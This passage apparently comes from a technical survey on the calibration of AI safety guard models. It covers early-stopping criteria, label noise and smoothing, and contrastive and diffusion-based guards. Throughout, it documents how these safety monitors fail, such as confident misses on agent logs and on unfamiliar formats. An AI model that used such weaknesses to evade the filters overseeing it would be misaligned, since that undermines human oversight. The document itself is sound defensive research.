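Newer guards aren't consistently better calibrated than older ones. Llama Guard 4 had a worse ECE, Brier score and log loss than Llama Guard 3. Its ECE and Brier score were both about 0.127, which is what one would expect if nearly all its scores were close to 0 or 1 and it was wrong about 13% of the time. To reach a log loss of 1.69 at that error rate, it must typically have given the correct label a probability of around two in a million when it was wrong. A review band around 0.5 would not catch such mistakes. Size seems to help a little within one family, as the ECE of Qwen3Guard fell from 0.166 with 0.6 billion parameters to 0.138 with 8 billion.

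These figures are lower than those from Liu and colleagues, even for the same guard on the same benchmark. On XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that includes many harmless ones with alarming words, Llama Guard 3 had an ECE of 0.139 in the earlier audit and 0.077 in this one. On ToxicChat, WildGuard's ECE was 0.198 in the earlier audit and 0.080 in this one. The wording of the guard's instructions, the number of bins and the version of the dataset can all change the ECE, and it isn't clear which of them did so here. Comparisons within one paper are safer than comparisons across papers, and a published ECE is a poor substitute for measuring the guard in the configuration a service will use.

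Liu and colleagues called on developers to measure calibration whenever they release a guard, and published their evaluation code to make this easier. LLaDA-Guard's developers reported calibration, and *ProbGuard* (2026) reports it for a guard that estimates the risk of an answer from its first few tokens. *ProbGuard* compares the guard's predictions with risk estimates computed from language models' output distributions, so a low ECE there means that the guard reproduces those estimates, which could themselves be wrong about what a person would call unsafe. None of the three comparisons described above includes gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI's open-weight guard, so they don't show whether its probabilities can be trusted.

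## Choosing when to stop training

The overconfidence of many published filters may come partly from how long their developers trained them. During training, developers save copies of the filter, called checkpoints. They compare the checkpoints on a validation set, labelled items kept out of training, and keep the one with the lowest log loss or the highest accuracy. If someone will recalibrate the filter afterwards, it is usually better to keep the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss after recalibration. The evidence for this comes from image and tabular classifiers, so applying it to misuse filters is an inference, although the mechanism behind it should affect any classifier trained on log loss.

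### Why confidence keeps growing

Developers normally train a filter by lowering cross-entropy, which is the log loss averaged over the training items. For a single item, let $m$ be the logit of the correct label minus the logit of the other label. The filter is right about the item if $m$ is above zero, and the item's loss is

$$\ln(1 + e^{-m}).$$

This loss shrinks as $m$ grows but never reaches zero. At $m = 2$ the filter already assigns the right label, yet raising $m$ to 4 cuts the loss from 0.127 to 0.018. Once a filter labels nearly all its training items correctly, training can still lower the loss by making the logits larger, which makes every score more extreme without changing any labels.

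The cost shows up on new items. Imagine a filter whose two logits differ by the same amount on every item, and which is right about all of its training items but only 90% of new ones:

| Difference between logits | Confidence | Log loss, training items | Log loss, new items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.327 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.418 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 0.800 |

Accuracy on new items is 90% in every row, but the log loss more than doubles because the wrong verdicts become increasingly confident. Log loss on the new items is lowest at a difference of about 2.2, which gives a confidence of 0.90. This can't be seen from the training items, because the filter makes no mistakes on them, so extra confidence never raises the loss.

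Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) described this pattern in image classifiers in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. They trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and cut the learning rate at epoch 250. Test error and test log loss both dropped immediately. For the rest of training, log loss rose while error fell from 29% to 27%, so the network's probabilities got worse even as it classified more images correctly. They suggested that the network's growing confidence explained this, but did not claim that their experiments proved it.

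Ranjan, Garg and colleagues (2024) measured this more directly in *Post-Hoc Reversal*. They fitted a temperature after each epoch, and the best value kept rising, so the network's predictions needed more and more softening. The training labels came from human annotators and were about 40% wrong, because the dataset's makers had picked an incorrect label wherever any of three annotators had given one. Safety labels are unlikely to be that bad. But they also compared cleaner and noisier labels for the same photographs, and the noisier the labels, the more the log loss deteriorated relative to the error. Safety filters will probably show some of this effect, since people disagree about what counts as unsafe.

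Training length also makes filters harder to compare. A guard may have a high ECE because its scores are worse, or only because its developers trained it for longer. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) recommends comparing models both before and after temperature scaling, since scaling removes differences in overall confidence that can hide other trends. Most published comparisons of guard models don't include results after scaling.

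### Splitting the loss into calibration and refinement

Stopping at the lowest validation loss looks like a reasonable compromise between accuracy and calibration. Berta and colleagues argue that it is a poor one, using a standard decomposition of the expected loss. Let $C$ be the true share of unsafe items among those that receive the same score as item $X$. Then for log loss, the Brier score and other proper losses,

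$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\ell(s(X), Y)]}_{\text{expected loss}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[d(s(X), C)]}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[e(C)]}_{\text{refinement error}}.$$

For log loss the two functions are

$$d(s,c) = c\ln\frac{c}{s} + (1-c)\ln\frac{1-c}{1-s}, \qquad e(c) = -c\ln c - (1-c)\ln(1-c).$$

The function $d$ is zero when the score equals the true share and grows as they move apart. The function $e$ is the uncertainty that remains about the label once the score is known. It is zero when every item with that score has the same label, and it peaks at 0.693 when half of them are unsafe.

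Filter A from the first section had a log loss of 0.572, and its fully corrected version, filter B, had 0.468. A's refinement error is therefore 0.468 and its calibration error is 0.104. (A's ECE of 0.106 is close to that only by coincidence, since this calibration error is a part of the log loss.)

What Berta and colleagues add is a way to measure the two parts without bins. They prove that the refinement error equals the lowest loss that anyone can reach by passing the filter's scores through some function $g$:

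$$\text{refinement error} = \min_g \; \mathbb{E}[\ell(g(s(X)), Y)].$$

Calibration error is the part of a classifier's loss that recalibration removes. A developer can therefore estimate it by recalibrating a checkpoint and measuring how much the loss falls. The loss that remains is an estimate of the error that recalibration can't fix.

Berta and colleagues tracked calibration error and refinement error while training an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a ten-class relative of CIFAR-100. Calibration error reached its minimum first, while refinement error kept falling. Total loss was lowest at an epoch between the two minima, so stopping there would have minimized neither error. They had turned off weight decay, a penalty on large weights, to make the effect easier to see, so the gap may be smaller in an ordinary training run.

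### An invented example over four epochs

The numbers below are made up to show how the choice works. All are validation log losses.

| Epoch | Calibration error | Refinement error | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.47 |

Stopping on validation loss picks epoch 2, and stopping on refinement error picks epoch 3. If recalibration removes all calibration error, the loss is 0.33 for the epoch 2 filter and 0.30 for the epoch 3 filter. Epoch 3 had a higher validation loss only because its scores were too extreme, which is easy to fix after training. Epoch 2's scores are worse at separating safe from unsafe items, and recalibration can't change that.

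If nobody is going to recalibrate the filter, epoch 2 is the right choice, since 0.37 is lower than 0.39. Recalibration doesn't have to be perfect for epoch 3 to win, though. Suppose it leaves a fraction $r$ of the calibration error in place at either epoch. Then epoch 3 is better as long as

$$0.30 + 0.09r < 0.33 + 0.04r,$$

which holds for any $r$ below 0.6. Removing a little over 40% of the calibration error is enough.

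### Estimating refinement error during training

In practice nobody can search over every possible function $g$, and a very flexible one would simply fit the noise in the validation set. Berta and colleagues use temperature scaling, which has one adjustable number, and take the validation loss after scaling as their estimate of refinement error. For a filter, the procedure would be:

1. Save checkpoints at regular intervals and let training run to its planned end.
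2. At each checkpoint, record the difference $z$ between the "unsafe" and "safe" logits for every validation item.
3. Find the temperature $T$ that gives $\sigma(z/T)$ the lowest log loss on those items, and write that loss down.
4. Keep the checkpoint with the lowest figure, then fit its final recalibration on the calibration set.

Running training to the planned end matters because many training scripts stop automatically once the raw validation loss has risen a few times in a row, which may be before they reach the better checkpoint. Ranjan and colleagues also saw the loss rise and later fall again in some runs with noisy labels.

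Fitting $T$ and measuring the loss on the same items did little harm in the experiments. A five-fold cross-validated version, which measures the loss only on items not used to fit $T$, performed about the same. If a checkpoint gets every validation item right, the loss keeps falling as $T$ approaches zero and the fitted confidence becomes infinite. Berta and colleagues guard against this by mixing a small amount of the uniform distribution into the scaled probabilities.

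Temperature scaling alone may be too simple for misuse filters, because it can't move the point at which the unsafe probability is 0.5. It therefore can't correct a filter that leans towards "safe" on everything, as Llama Guard 3 appears to do, and the estimated refinement error would include that lean. Berta and colleagues note that data with unequal classes need an added constant, so that the corrected score is $\sigma(z/T + b)$. Unsafe items are rare in most real traffic, so a filter developer should probably fit both $T$ and $b$. With the constant added, two checkpoints that rank items equally well but lean in different directions get similar estimates of refinement error.

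### What the experiments found

In their vision experiments, Berta and colleagues trained ResNet-18 and the larger WideResNet on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They held back a tenth of the training data for validation, trained for 300 epochs and repeated each run ten times. The table gives the average test log loss, after temperature scaling, of the checkpoint each criterion chose.

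| Network and dataset | Log loss | Accuracy | Brier score | Refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.161 | 0.155 | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 1.015 | 1.001 | 1.014 | 0.983 |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 0.120 | 0.124 | 0.118 | 0.119 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.123 | 0.122 | 0.121 | 0.120 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.798 | 0.791 | 0.803 | 0.771 |
| WideResNet, SVHN | 0.109 | 0.112 | 0.110 | 0.109 |

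Stopping on refinement did at least as well as stopping on log loss in every row, with gains from zero to about 4%. Only the CIFAR-100 improvements are clearly larger than the variation between runs. The benefit on CIFAR-10 is easier to see in accuracy, which rose from 94.6% to 95.1% for ResNet-18 and from 95.9% to 96.3% for WideResNet. Both models therefore made roughly 10% fewer errors without extra training. ECE after scaling hardly differed between the criteria, so a developer who looked only at the final ECE would have missed the improvement.

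The other experiments used 196 tabular datasets, where each item is a row of numbers or categories, and three kinds of model, including boosted decision trees. Stopping on refinement lowered the log loss on most of the 65 datasets with at least 10,000 items. The experiments also used the same criterion to choose each model's settings from 30 random configurations, so the gains don't come from the stopping point alone. Results on smaller datasets were noisy, and the advantage became visible at around 10,000 items, of which 1,600 were for validation.

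That sample size is a problem for filters because some safety datasets have only a few hundred validation items. If the loss difference between two checkpoints has a standard deviation of 0.4 across items, the average difference over 200 validation items has a standard error of 0.028, almost as large as the gap of 0.03 in the four-epoch example. With 1,600 items, the standard error is 0.01. A developer with a small validation set could use cross-validation, or treat checkpoints with similar losses as tied and choose between them on other grounds.

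Ranjan and colleagues report larger gains, but they combined temperature scaling with averaging the weights of checkpoints from the same run and averaging the outputs of several separately trained networks. On a dataset of satellite images, choosing the epoch by its performance after all three steps cut test error by more than 3 percentage points compared with choosing the epoch first and applying the steps afterwards. Temperature scaling can't change a verdict, so the averaging must account for that drop in error. They also tested one language model, on an instruction-tuning dataset. Choosing the checkpoint this way made the combined method's improvement on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, more than one and a half times as large. Of these experiments, this one is the closest to training a guard model, but answering knowledge questions is quite different from scoring content for harm. Berta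 and colleagues suggest that refinement-based stopping could help when fine-tuning large pretrained models, and leave that for future work.

### Why the two minima differ even in a simple model

Berta and colleagues also derived the effect for logistic regression, so it doesn't require overfitting in deep networks. In logistic regression, the filter is a single weight vector $w$ and the score is $\sigma(w^\top x)$. They assume that the two classes are equally common and that the features of each class follow a normal distribution, with the same shape but different centres.

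In this model, the direction of $w$ determines how well the filter separates the classes, which Berta and colleagues call its expertise, $a$. The error rate is $\Phi(-a/2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the refinement error also depends only on $a$. The length of $w$, relative to the spread of the data, determines the filter's confidence level, which is how extreme its scores are. The filter is calibrated exactly when its confidence level equals $a$. For example, a filter with an expertise of 2 has an error rate of 16%. If its confidence level is 4, it is overconfident, and a temperature of 2 corrects this completely without changing the error rate.

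Training does not ensure that the length of the weight vector matches the model's expertise. Berta and colleagues showed this by varying the strength of a penalty on large weights, in the limit of many features and many training items. The penalty strength that minimised calibration error generally differed from the one that minimised refinement error. In a case where the best possible classifier has a 10% error rate, choosing the penalty by refinement error lowered the final log loss by 2%. In the most favourable settings, the reduction was up to 25%.

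The order of the two minima depended on the data. Calibration error reached its minimum first, as in the vision experiments, when most features were about equally informative, but refinement error usually did when a few good features were mixed with many poor ones. It isn't clear which case better describes a misuse filter, and weakening a penalty is only loosely similar to training for more epochs. Still, this is a reason to measure refinement error at each checkpoint instead of just adding an epoch past the lowest validation loss.

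### How the stopping criteria compare

**Accuracy and F1** depend only on verdicts at one threshold, not on the classifier's confidence. Selecting by them tends to favour late checkpoints, as Berta and colleagues found on the tabular data, and late checkpoints are often badly overconfident. Recalibration can correct the overconfidence, but log loss was often poor even after scaling when checkpoints were chosen by accuracy. Accuracy is also a coarse measure. At 90% accuracy on 1,000 items, the standard error is about one percentage point, so a half-point difference between checkpoints may be noise. F1 can also be higher for one checkpoint just because its scores happen to suit a threshold of 0.5, as when LLaDA-Guard scored above Qwen3Guard on ToxicChat.

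Log loss is the right criterion for a filter that will be deployed with its raw scores. In the tabular experiments, it led to the earliest stopping on average because it rises sharply as a model becomes overconfident. A developer who plans to recalibrate would miss out on useful training by stopping that early. A few mislabelled validation items can also determine which checkpoint is selected. The Brier score is less sensitive to both problems, and Berta and colleagues recommend it to developers who don't want to fit a temperature at every checkpoint.

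ECE is a bad stopping criterion. In the four-epoch example, selecting by ECE would probably lead to epoch 1, where calibration error is lowest but the filter is worst at telling safe from unsafe. On balanced validation data, it would lead to the constant filter C from the first section. ECE is useful for describing a checkpoint chosen by another criterion.

**Refinement error** favours the checkpoint whose scores separate the classes best. Someone must then recalibrate the filter, and this criterion needs more validation data than accuracy does to show a reliable benefit. It also averages over the whole range of scores, while a deployed filter often operates at one extreme of that range.

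In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) show how far an average can diverge from performance at the threshold a service will use. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B as a filter for three epochs on about 128,000 examples with written reasoning, then compared the fine-tuned model with the original on nine safety test sets. They measured accuracy and the share of unsafe items caught when the threshold allows only 1% false alarms.

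| How the model gives its verdict | Accuracy, before and after | Caught at 1% false alarms, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 80.0% → 76.9% | 31.8% → 40.0% |
| After writing out its reasoning | 77.7% → 80.6% | 29.5% → 13.8% |

At a 1% false alarm rate, fine-tuning raised the direct filter's catch rate and lowered the reasoning filter's, while accuracy moved the opposite way for both. A service that can tolerate only 1% false alarms would therefore draw the wrong conclusion from accuracy. Chegini and colleagues attribute the reasoning filter's poor catch rate to its extreme scores, which left confident false alarms mixed in with correct flags at the top of the range. Temperature scaling can't separate them because it doesn't change the order of the scores.

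This compares only the start and end of training, but it suggests that a sensible second step for filters is to shortlist a few checkpoints by refinement error, then compare their miss rates at the false-alarm rate the service intends to use. That comparison needs many safe validation items, because with 1,000 of them, the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate depends on the ten that score highest.

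### Filters trained for one to three epochs

The image classifiers above trained for 100 epochs or more, while developers often fine-tune a language model into a filter in one to three. For example, *Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) trained a filter based on BERT for two epochs, and filters based on GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B for one epoch each. With so few epochs, saving a checkpoint only at the end of each one leaves few to choose from. A run over 128,000 examples in batches of 128 takes 1,000 steps per epoch, so saving every 100 steps gives ten checkpoints per epoch.

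Confidence should also grow differently in the first epoch than in later ones, because every item is new to the filter. A confident mistake still produces a high loss, so larger logits reduce the loss only as far as the filter's accuracy on new items supports them. From the second epoch on, the filter trains on items it has already fitted, so the mechanism described earlier can start to operate, and signs of memorisation are likely to increase. This suggests examining checkpoints from the end of the first epoch onwards most closely. The argument is weaker for training sets with many near-copies, such as one jailbreak template wrapped around hundreds of different requests, because the filter effectively trains on the same text many times in one epoch.

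A filter trained for a single epoch can still make confident mistakes. On a test set of 100 harmful and 100 harmless items from ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-written toxic and benign statements, the Llama filter trained by Kezins and colleagues gave every harmful item a score of at least 0.80. But on 10,000 harmful items from the same dataset, each of their filters gave some items scores of 0.07 or lower. Even a well-calibrated filter will score a few harmful items that low, so these cases don't prove overconfidence. However, they are the errors that affect log loss most, and a validation set with only 100 harmful items can easily contain none of them.

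The learning rate complicates comparisons within an epoch. Most schedules lower it towards the end of training, and the drop in error that Guo and colleagues saw at epoch 250 came from such a cut. A checkpoint from the middle of a run may therefore look worse than a filter from a shorter run whose learning rate fell earlier. If a middle checkpoint performs best, retraining with the schedule shortened to end there is worthwhile. Averaging the weights of neighbouring checkpoints takes less compute than retraining. In experiments by Ranjan and colleagues, performance fluctuated from epoch to epoch for single checkpoints but changed smoothly for averaged ones, which made the best stopping point easier to identify.

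### When validation data resembles the training data

All of these criteria depend on the validation set being representative of the content the filter will screen once deployed. Developers often split their data at random, which puts items from the same sources, and sometimes near-copies of the same item, in both the training and validation sets. The validation loss can then keep falling while the filter gets worse on new content.

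Suppose, as another invented case, that 30% of the validation items are close copies of training items. The figures are log losses after recalibration.

| Checkpoint | Near-copies (30%) | Other items (70%) | Whole validation set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.326 |
| Later | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.321 |

The later checkpoint scores better on the validation set, even though it is clearly worse on the items that resemble nothing in training. Recalibration doesn't help, because the problem is the data, not the criterion. A temperature fitted on this set would also be too low, because the near-copies of training items make the filter's confidence look justified.

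A filter can score higher on test data from sources it was trained on, and the reasoning filter trained by Chegini and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much. Its accuracy averaged 84.6% on the five test sets whose sources had also supplied training data and 75.4% on the other four, though some of that gap may exist because the other four were harder. Ranjan and colleagues found that the choice of epoch mattered more on unfamiliar data. When the satellite images for validation and testing came from a different distribution than the training images, their method cut test error by more than 5 points instead of 3.

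A developer can reduce the problem by finding near-copies before splitting the data and keeping each group on one side of the split. Holding out at least one complete source for validation also helps, ideally the one most like the service's real traffic. If the best checkpoint on the held-out source comes much earlier than the best one on a random split, the filter is probably learning features specific to its training sources in the later steps, and the earlier checkpoint is the safer choice.

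## How data, objective and fine-tuning method affect calibration

Besides when to stop training, a developer has to choose the training labels, the loss, how the filter produces its score and which weights to update. Each choice can make all the logits larger or smaller, which a fitted temperature undoes, or change how well the scores separate safe from unsafe content, which recalibration can't change. Few papers on guard models measure the two effects separately. When a paper reports better calibration, it's often unclear whether an ordinary filter would have done as well after temperature scaling.

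### Class balance and wrong labels

When a filter is trained on log loss, its scores depend on the share of unsafe items in the training data. Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, found an accidental example when they audited Aegis 2.0, a public dataset of labelled prompts. One of its files repeats 3,363 unsafe prompts already in the training set. With these copies, 59.1% of the training prompts are unsafe, compared with 52.8% of the test prompts. If nothing else differs between the two sets, a filter trained on this data gives a score of 0.56 to a test prompt whose true probability of being unsafe is 0.50.

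That error is small, but the share of unsafe messages usually differs much more between a training set and real traffic. If 2% of a service's traffic is unsafe, and its safe and unsafe messages otherwise resemble those in the training data, a message that the same filter scores at 0.90 has only a 0.11 probability of being unsafe.

The audit also gives a rough estimate of how noisy safety labels are. Aegis 2.0 has 219 test prompts that also appear in the training set, and 34 of them have the opposite label there. If each label is wrong independently with probability $\rho$, two labels for the same prompt disagree with probability $2\rho(1-\rho)$. Under this assumption, a disagreement rate of 34 in 219 implies that about 8.5% of labels are wrong. Prompts that appear twice may be unusual, but if the estimate is close, no filter can agree with the test labels more than about 91.5% of the time,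 and an average confidence of 0.98 would be too high for any filter.

Noise can make a filter either underconfident or overconfident. Suppose a fraction $c$ of the items in some group are truly unsafe, and labellers flip each label with probability $\rho$. The score that minimises the expected log loss for the group is

$$s = c(1-2\rho) + \rho.$$

With $\rho = 0.085$, a filter that has learned the general pattern assigns clearly unsafe items a probability of 0.915, which is underconfident when measured against corrected labels. But if training continues for several epochs, the filter can memorise individual labels, including the wrong ones. Its confidence on the training items then approaches 1, and it becomes overconfident on new items. This would explain why Ranjan and colleagues saw log loss worsen more on photographs with noisier labels.

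### Label smoothing and soft labels

Label smoothing replaces the training labels 1 and 0 with less extreme numbers. With a smoothing amount $\varepsilon$, the target is $1-\varepsilon/2$ for an unsafe item and $\varepsilon/2$ for a safe one, which gives 0.95 and 0.05 when $\varepsilon = 0.1$. With ordinary labels, the loss on an unsafe item keeps falling as the logit difference grows, so long training runs make the classifier overconfident. With smoothing at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the loss is lowest at a difference of $\ln(0.95/0.05) \approx 2.9$, and increasing the difference further raises it.

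Label smoothing has the same average effect as random label noise with $\rho = \varepsilon/2$, so it also makes an otherwise calibrated filter underconfident. For a group of items that are 80% unsafe, the score that minimizes the training loss under $\varepsilon = 0.1$ is 0.77. The error is worse at low scores, where most real traffic belongs. A filter that reproduces its smoothed targets never scores anything below 0.05, so its scores for 10,000 harmless messages would imply at least 500 unsafe ones. Smoothing also softens the labels for a blatant request for a bomb recipe and a borderline medical question by the same amount.

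Soft labels do distinguish between such cases. If four of five annotators call an item unsafe, its training target is 0.8. Unmodified log loss works with fractional targets, and a filter trained this way learns to predict the share of annotators who would call an item unsafe. Developers more often reduce the votes to a single label, and the rule they use changes what the filter's predicted probability means. The table assumes three annotators who vote independently.

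| Share of people who would call the item unsafe | Average soft label | Chance that a majority of three says unsafe | Chance that at least one of three says unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.49 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

A filter can be calibrated to only one of the last three columns. If a developer trains on soft labels and tests against majority labels, the filter will look underconfident even if it has learned the soft labels perfectly. The test labels should follow the same rule as the training labels, and that rule should match what the service's operators want the score to mean.

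This argument rests on the mathematics of the loss, and there is little direct evidence from misuse filters. Alderete and colleagues and the developers of the two new guards described below all trained on one hard label per item, so their results don't show how much label smoothing or soft labels would help.

### A loss that compares versions of the same case

A harmful request can reach a filter as a single prompt, as part of a long conversation, or inside the log of a tool-using AI agent. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) found that guards calibrated on one of these formats can be badly calibrated on another. The 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard had an average ECE of 6.5% on eight ordinary sets of prompts and responses, but 43.4% on three benchmarks in unfamiliar formats. Every open guard they tested had an ECE above 30% on at least one of those three benchmarks.

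Their remedy, UniGuard, starts from the small Qwen3Guard model. They took 1,000 cases from public safety datasets and used a language model to rewrite each one as a conversation and as several agent logs. With the original prompts and responses, this gave 8,482 training items. They trained the whole model for two epochs on the sum of three losses. The first is ordinary cross-entropy, and the second is a contrastive loss that makes the model's internal vectors for versions of the same case similar to each other and different from those of other cases.

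The third loss deals with confidence. For version $i$ of a case, let $c_i$ be the filter's confidence in the label it chose, and let $r_i$ be the average probability it gives to the true label on the other versions of that case in the same batch. With the weights Pham and colleagues used, the loss averages the following over all versions:

$$0.2\,\max(0,\; c_i - r_i - 0.05)^2 \;+\; 0.1\,\max(0,\; r_i - c_i - 0.05)^2.$$

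The first term penalises confidence that is more than 0.05 above $r_i$, and the second penalises confidence that is more than 0.05 below it. Overconfidence is penalised twice as heavily because a person can review a low-confidence verdict, while a confident mistake takes effect without review. Suppose a filter correctly flags a prompt with confidence 0.99 but gives "unsafe" only 0.60 when the same request appears in an agent log. The excess after the margin is 0.34, so the penalty on the prompt is 0.2 × 0.34² = 0.023. Each batch held only two versions of a case, so in practice $r_i$ came from a single other version.

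On the three benchmarks in new formats, UniGuard raised F1 by 45.12 points on average over the model it started from and cut ECE by 35.41 points. The starting point was very low. On one benchmark the original Qwen3Guard had an F1 of 4.3%, so it missed nearly everything, and much of its ECE came from confident "safe" verdicts on unsafe content. The variants that Pham and colleagues trained are more informative about the cause. These are averages over the three benchmarks, in percent:

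| Model | F1 | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 23.6 | 43.4 |
| UniGuard | 68.7 | 7.9 |
| Without the contrastive loss | 48.2 | 8.4 |
| Without the confidence loss | 69.2 | 30.0 |
| Without either | 55.7 | 32.8 |
| Temperature scaling instead of the confidence loss | 68.5 | 18.5 |
| Contextual calibration instead | 68.5 | 15.3 |
| Thermometer instead | 68.6 | 10.2 |

The contrastive loss mostly improved the verdicts, while the confidence loss accounts for about 22 of the 35 points of improvement in ECE. Without the contrastive loss, the model's ECE was nearly the same as UniGuard's but its F1 was 20 points lower, which is another case of a poor classifier being well calibrated.

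The comparison with temperature scaling overstates UniGuard's advantage. Pham and colleagues fitted the temperature on held-out cases in UniGuard's own training formats, where the filter is probably right most of the time, and then applied it to formats where the filter is often wrong. A temperature fitted that way will be too low, yet it still removed about half of the excess ECE. Thermometer, which uses a small extra model to predict a suitable temperature for each task, came within about two points of UniGuard. A fairer test would fit the temperature on a few hundred labelled items in the new format, as a careful service would. UniGuard's advantage is clearest for a service that has no such items.

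Pham and colleagues also report one figure per model, with no range over repeated training runs. Temperature scaling can't change a verdict, so it should leave F1 unchanged, yet F1 on one benchmark was 64.7 with temperature scaling and 66.8 for the model trained without the confidence loss. The two rows seem to come from different runs, so differences of a point or two in the table may be noise, but the gap between 8% and 30% is much too large to dismiss as noise.

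### Whether the confidence target stays informative

The quantity $r_i$ is meant to estimate how reliable the filter is on a case, but it comes from cases the filter is training on. Once the filter gives the true label a probability of at least 0.95 on every version, $c_i - r_i$ can't exceed 0.05 and the penalty is zero. Cross-entropy training still increases the logits, so the overconfidence described in the previous section begins to build up just when the penalty disappears.

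The penalty is weak even before that point. When the filter labels an item correctly, raising $c$ lowers the cross-entropy at a rate of $1/c$, which is at least 1, while the overconfidence term grows at a rate of at most 2 × 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.38. The combined loss on these items therefore still falls as confidence rises, so the new term can slow the growth of confidence but not reverse it. That could be enough in a two-epoch run, as the measured ECE suggests, but the benefit might shrink with longer training.

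The penalty also doesn't apply to some confident mistakes. If the filter gives one version the wrong label with confidence 0.97 and another version the right label with probability 0.95, the gap is within the margin. This is a minor flaw because cross-entropy still penalises the mistake heavily.

A developer using this loss should track the average $r_i$ both during training and on held-out cases. If the average is near 1 in training but 0.85 on held-out cases, the target no longer reflects how reliable the filter is on new content. One possible fix is to train two copies on different halves of the cases and use each copy to compute $r_i$ for the other's half. This doubles the amount of training and is untested for this loss.

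Pham and colleagues also simulated a review queue. They set a confidence cutoff on held-out training cases, aiming to accept at least 80% of verdicts without review, and applied it to the new formats. UniGuard came much closer to that target, accepting 73% to 78% of verdicts, while the version without the confidence loss accepted only 34% to 42%. However, F1 on the accepted verdicts was lower for UniGuard (67% to 82%) than for the other version (80% to 88%). The experiment doesn't show which model's confidence better separates correct verdicts from mistakes, because that would require comparing the models at the same share of accepted verdicts.

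On ordinary prompts and responses, UniGuard's average ECE differed from the original model's by only 0.04 points, so a service that handles only these has little reason to use it. On one of these sets, OpenAI's moderation benchmark, Lek and colleagues measured an ECE of 28.8% for the same small Qwen3Guard, while Pham and colleagues measured 4.5%. Lek and colleagues ran the model in its strict mode, which counts borderline content as unsafe, and its F1 was 66% instead of 79%. This stricter definition of "unsafe" probably explains much of the difference in ECE.

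### Scoring the text instead of the verdict

Most guard models learn to predict a one-word verdict from the text before it. A few words in the prompt may be enough to predict the verdict on the training set, and the filter then becomes very confident whenever those words appear. LLaDA-Guard, built by Lek and colleagues, instead measures how well each possible label explains the text.

The underlying model, LLaDA, is a masked diffusion language model, meaning that it learned to fill in hidden words anywhere in a text instead of predicting the next word. To score a prompt, LLaDA-Guard follows these steps:

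1. Put the label "unsafe" in view and hide a random 15% of the prompt's tokens.
2. Add up the log-probabilities that the model gives to the hidden tokens, and scale the sum up to the length of the whole prompt.
3. Repeat with other random sets of hidden tokens, three in all by default, and average the results to get $\hat\ell(\text{unsafe})$.
4. Do the same with the label "safe" to get $\hat\ell(\text{safe})$.
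5. Report the unsafe probability $\sigma\bigl(\hat\ell(\text{unsafe}) - \hat\ell(\text{safe})\bigr)$.

Suppose a prompt has 40 tokens, 6 of them hidden, and the log-probability of each hidden token is on average 0.1 higher under "unsafe" than under "safe". The total difference is 0.6, which becomes 4.0 when scaled to all 40 tokens and gives an unsafe probability of 0.98. Weak evidence from many words can therefore decide the verdict without any single word being decisive. When Lek and colleagues revealed test prompts a tenth at a time, the scores of ordinary guards often jumped from near 0 to near 1 at one phrase, while LLaDA-Guard's rose more gradually.

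This method does not guarantee calibration. With the same evidence per token, a 400-token prompt would have a difference of 40, which is practically certain, even though neighbouring words repeat much of the same evidence. Lek and colleagues counter this by also training on the log loss of the final probability. The random choice of hidden tokens also adds noise to each score. On the Aegis 2.0 validation set, averaging over more random choices consistently lowered ECE.

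LLaDA-Guard's average ECE of 0.0875 was lower than that of every compared guard that predicts the verdict directly, but it had the lowest ECE on only one of the seven benchmarks. On OpenAI's moderation set, its ECE was 0.160, more than double Llama Guard 3's 0.071. Without the benchmark that contains only harmless prompts, LLaDA-Guard's average was 0.077 and WildGuard's was 0.088.

It's also unclear how much of LLaDA-Guard's lead comes from its scoring method, because its base model and training data differ from those of the other guards too. When Lek and colleagues read a direct verdict from the same trained weights, F1 averaged 79%, against 83% with the full method. They gave no ECE for the direct version, and the comparison favours the full method because the weights were trained for its kind of score. A cleaner experiment would train the same base model on the same 40,000 examples to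 predict the verdict, then compare it with LLaDA-Guard after recalibrating both. The full method also needs six passes through the model per item by default, while a direct guard typically needs one.

### Reasoning before the verdict

Some developers train a filter to write out its reasoning before giving a verdict. This tends to improve accuracy but makes the scores more extreme. The filter that Chegini and colleagues fine-tuned was more accurate with reasoning, but at a 1% false-alarm rate it caught only 13.8% of unsafe items, compared with 40.0% without reasoning.

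To see how false alarms develop, Chegini and colleagues stopped the reasoning after each token and measured the probability of an unsafe verdict. For one harmless prompt, it rose from 9% to 99%. Averaged over all the false alarms, the probability rose steadily during the reasoning. The same pattern appeared in models without safety training. At a 1% false-alarm rate, QwQ-32B, a general reasoning model, caught 16.8% of unsafe items with reasoning on and 30.6% with it off.

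There is a simple reason to expect extreme scores. After the model has written "this request seeks instructions for making a weapon", the next verdict is almost certain to be "unsafe". The score then gives the probability of the verdict given that particular piece of reasoning, while the service needs the probability given the prompt alone:

$$P(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{\text{reasoning}} P(\text{reasoning} \mid \text{prompt})\; P(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{prompt, reasoning}).$$

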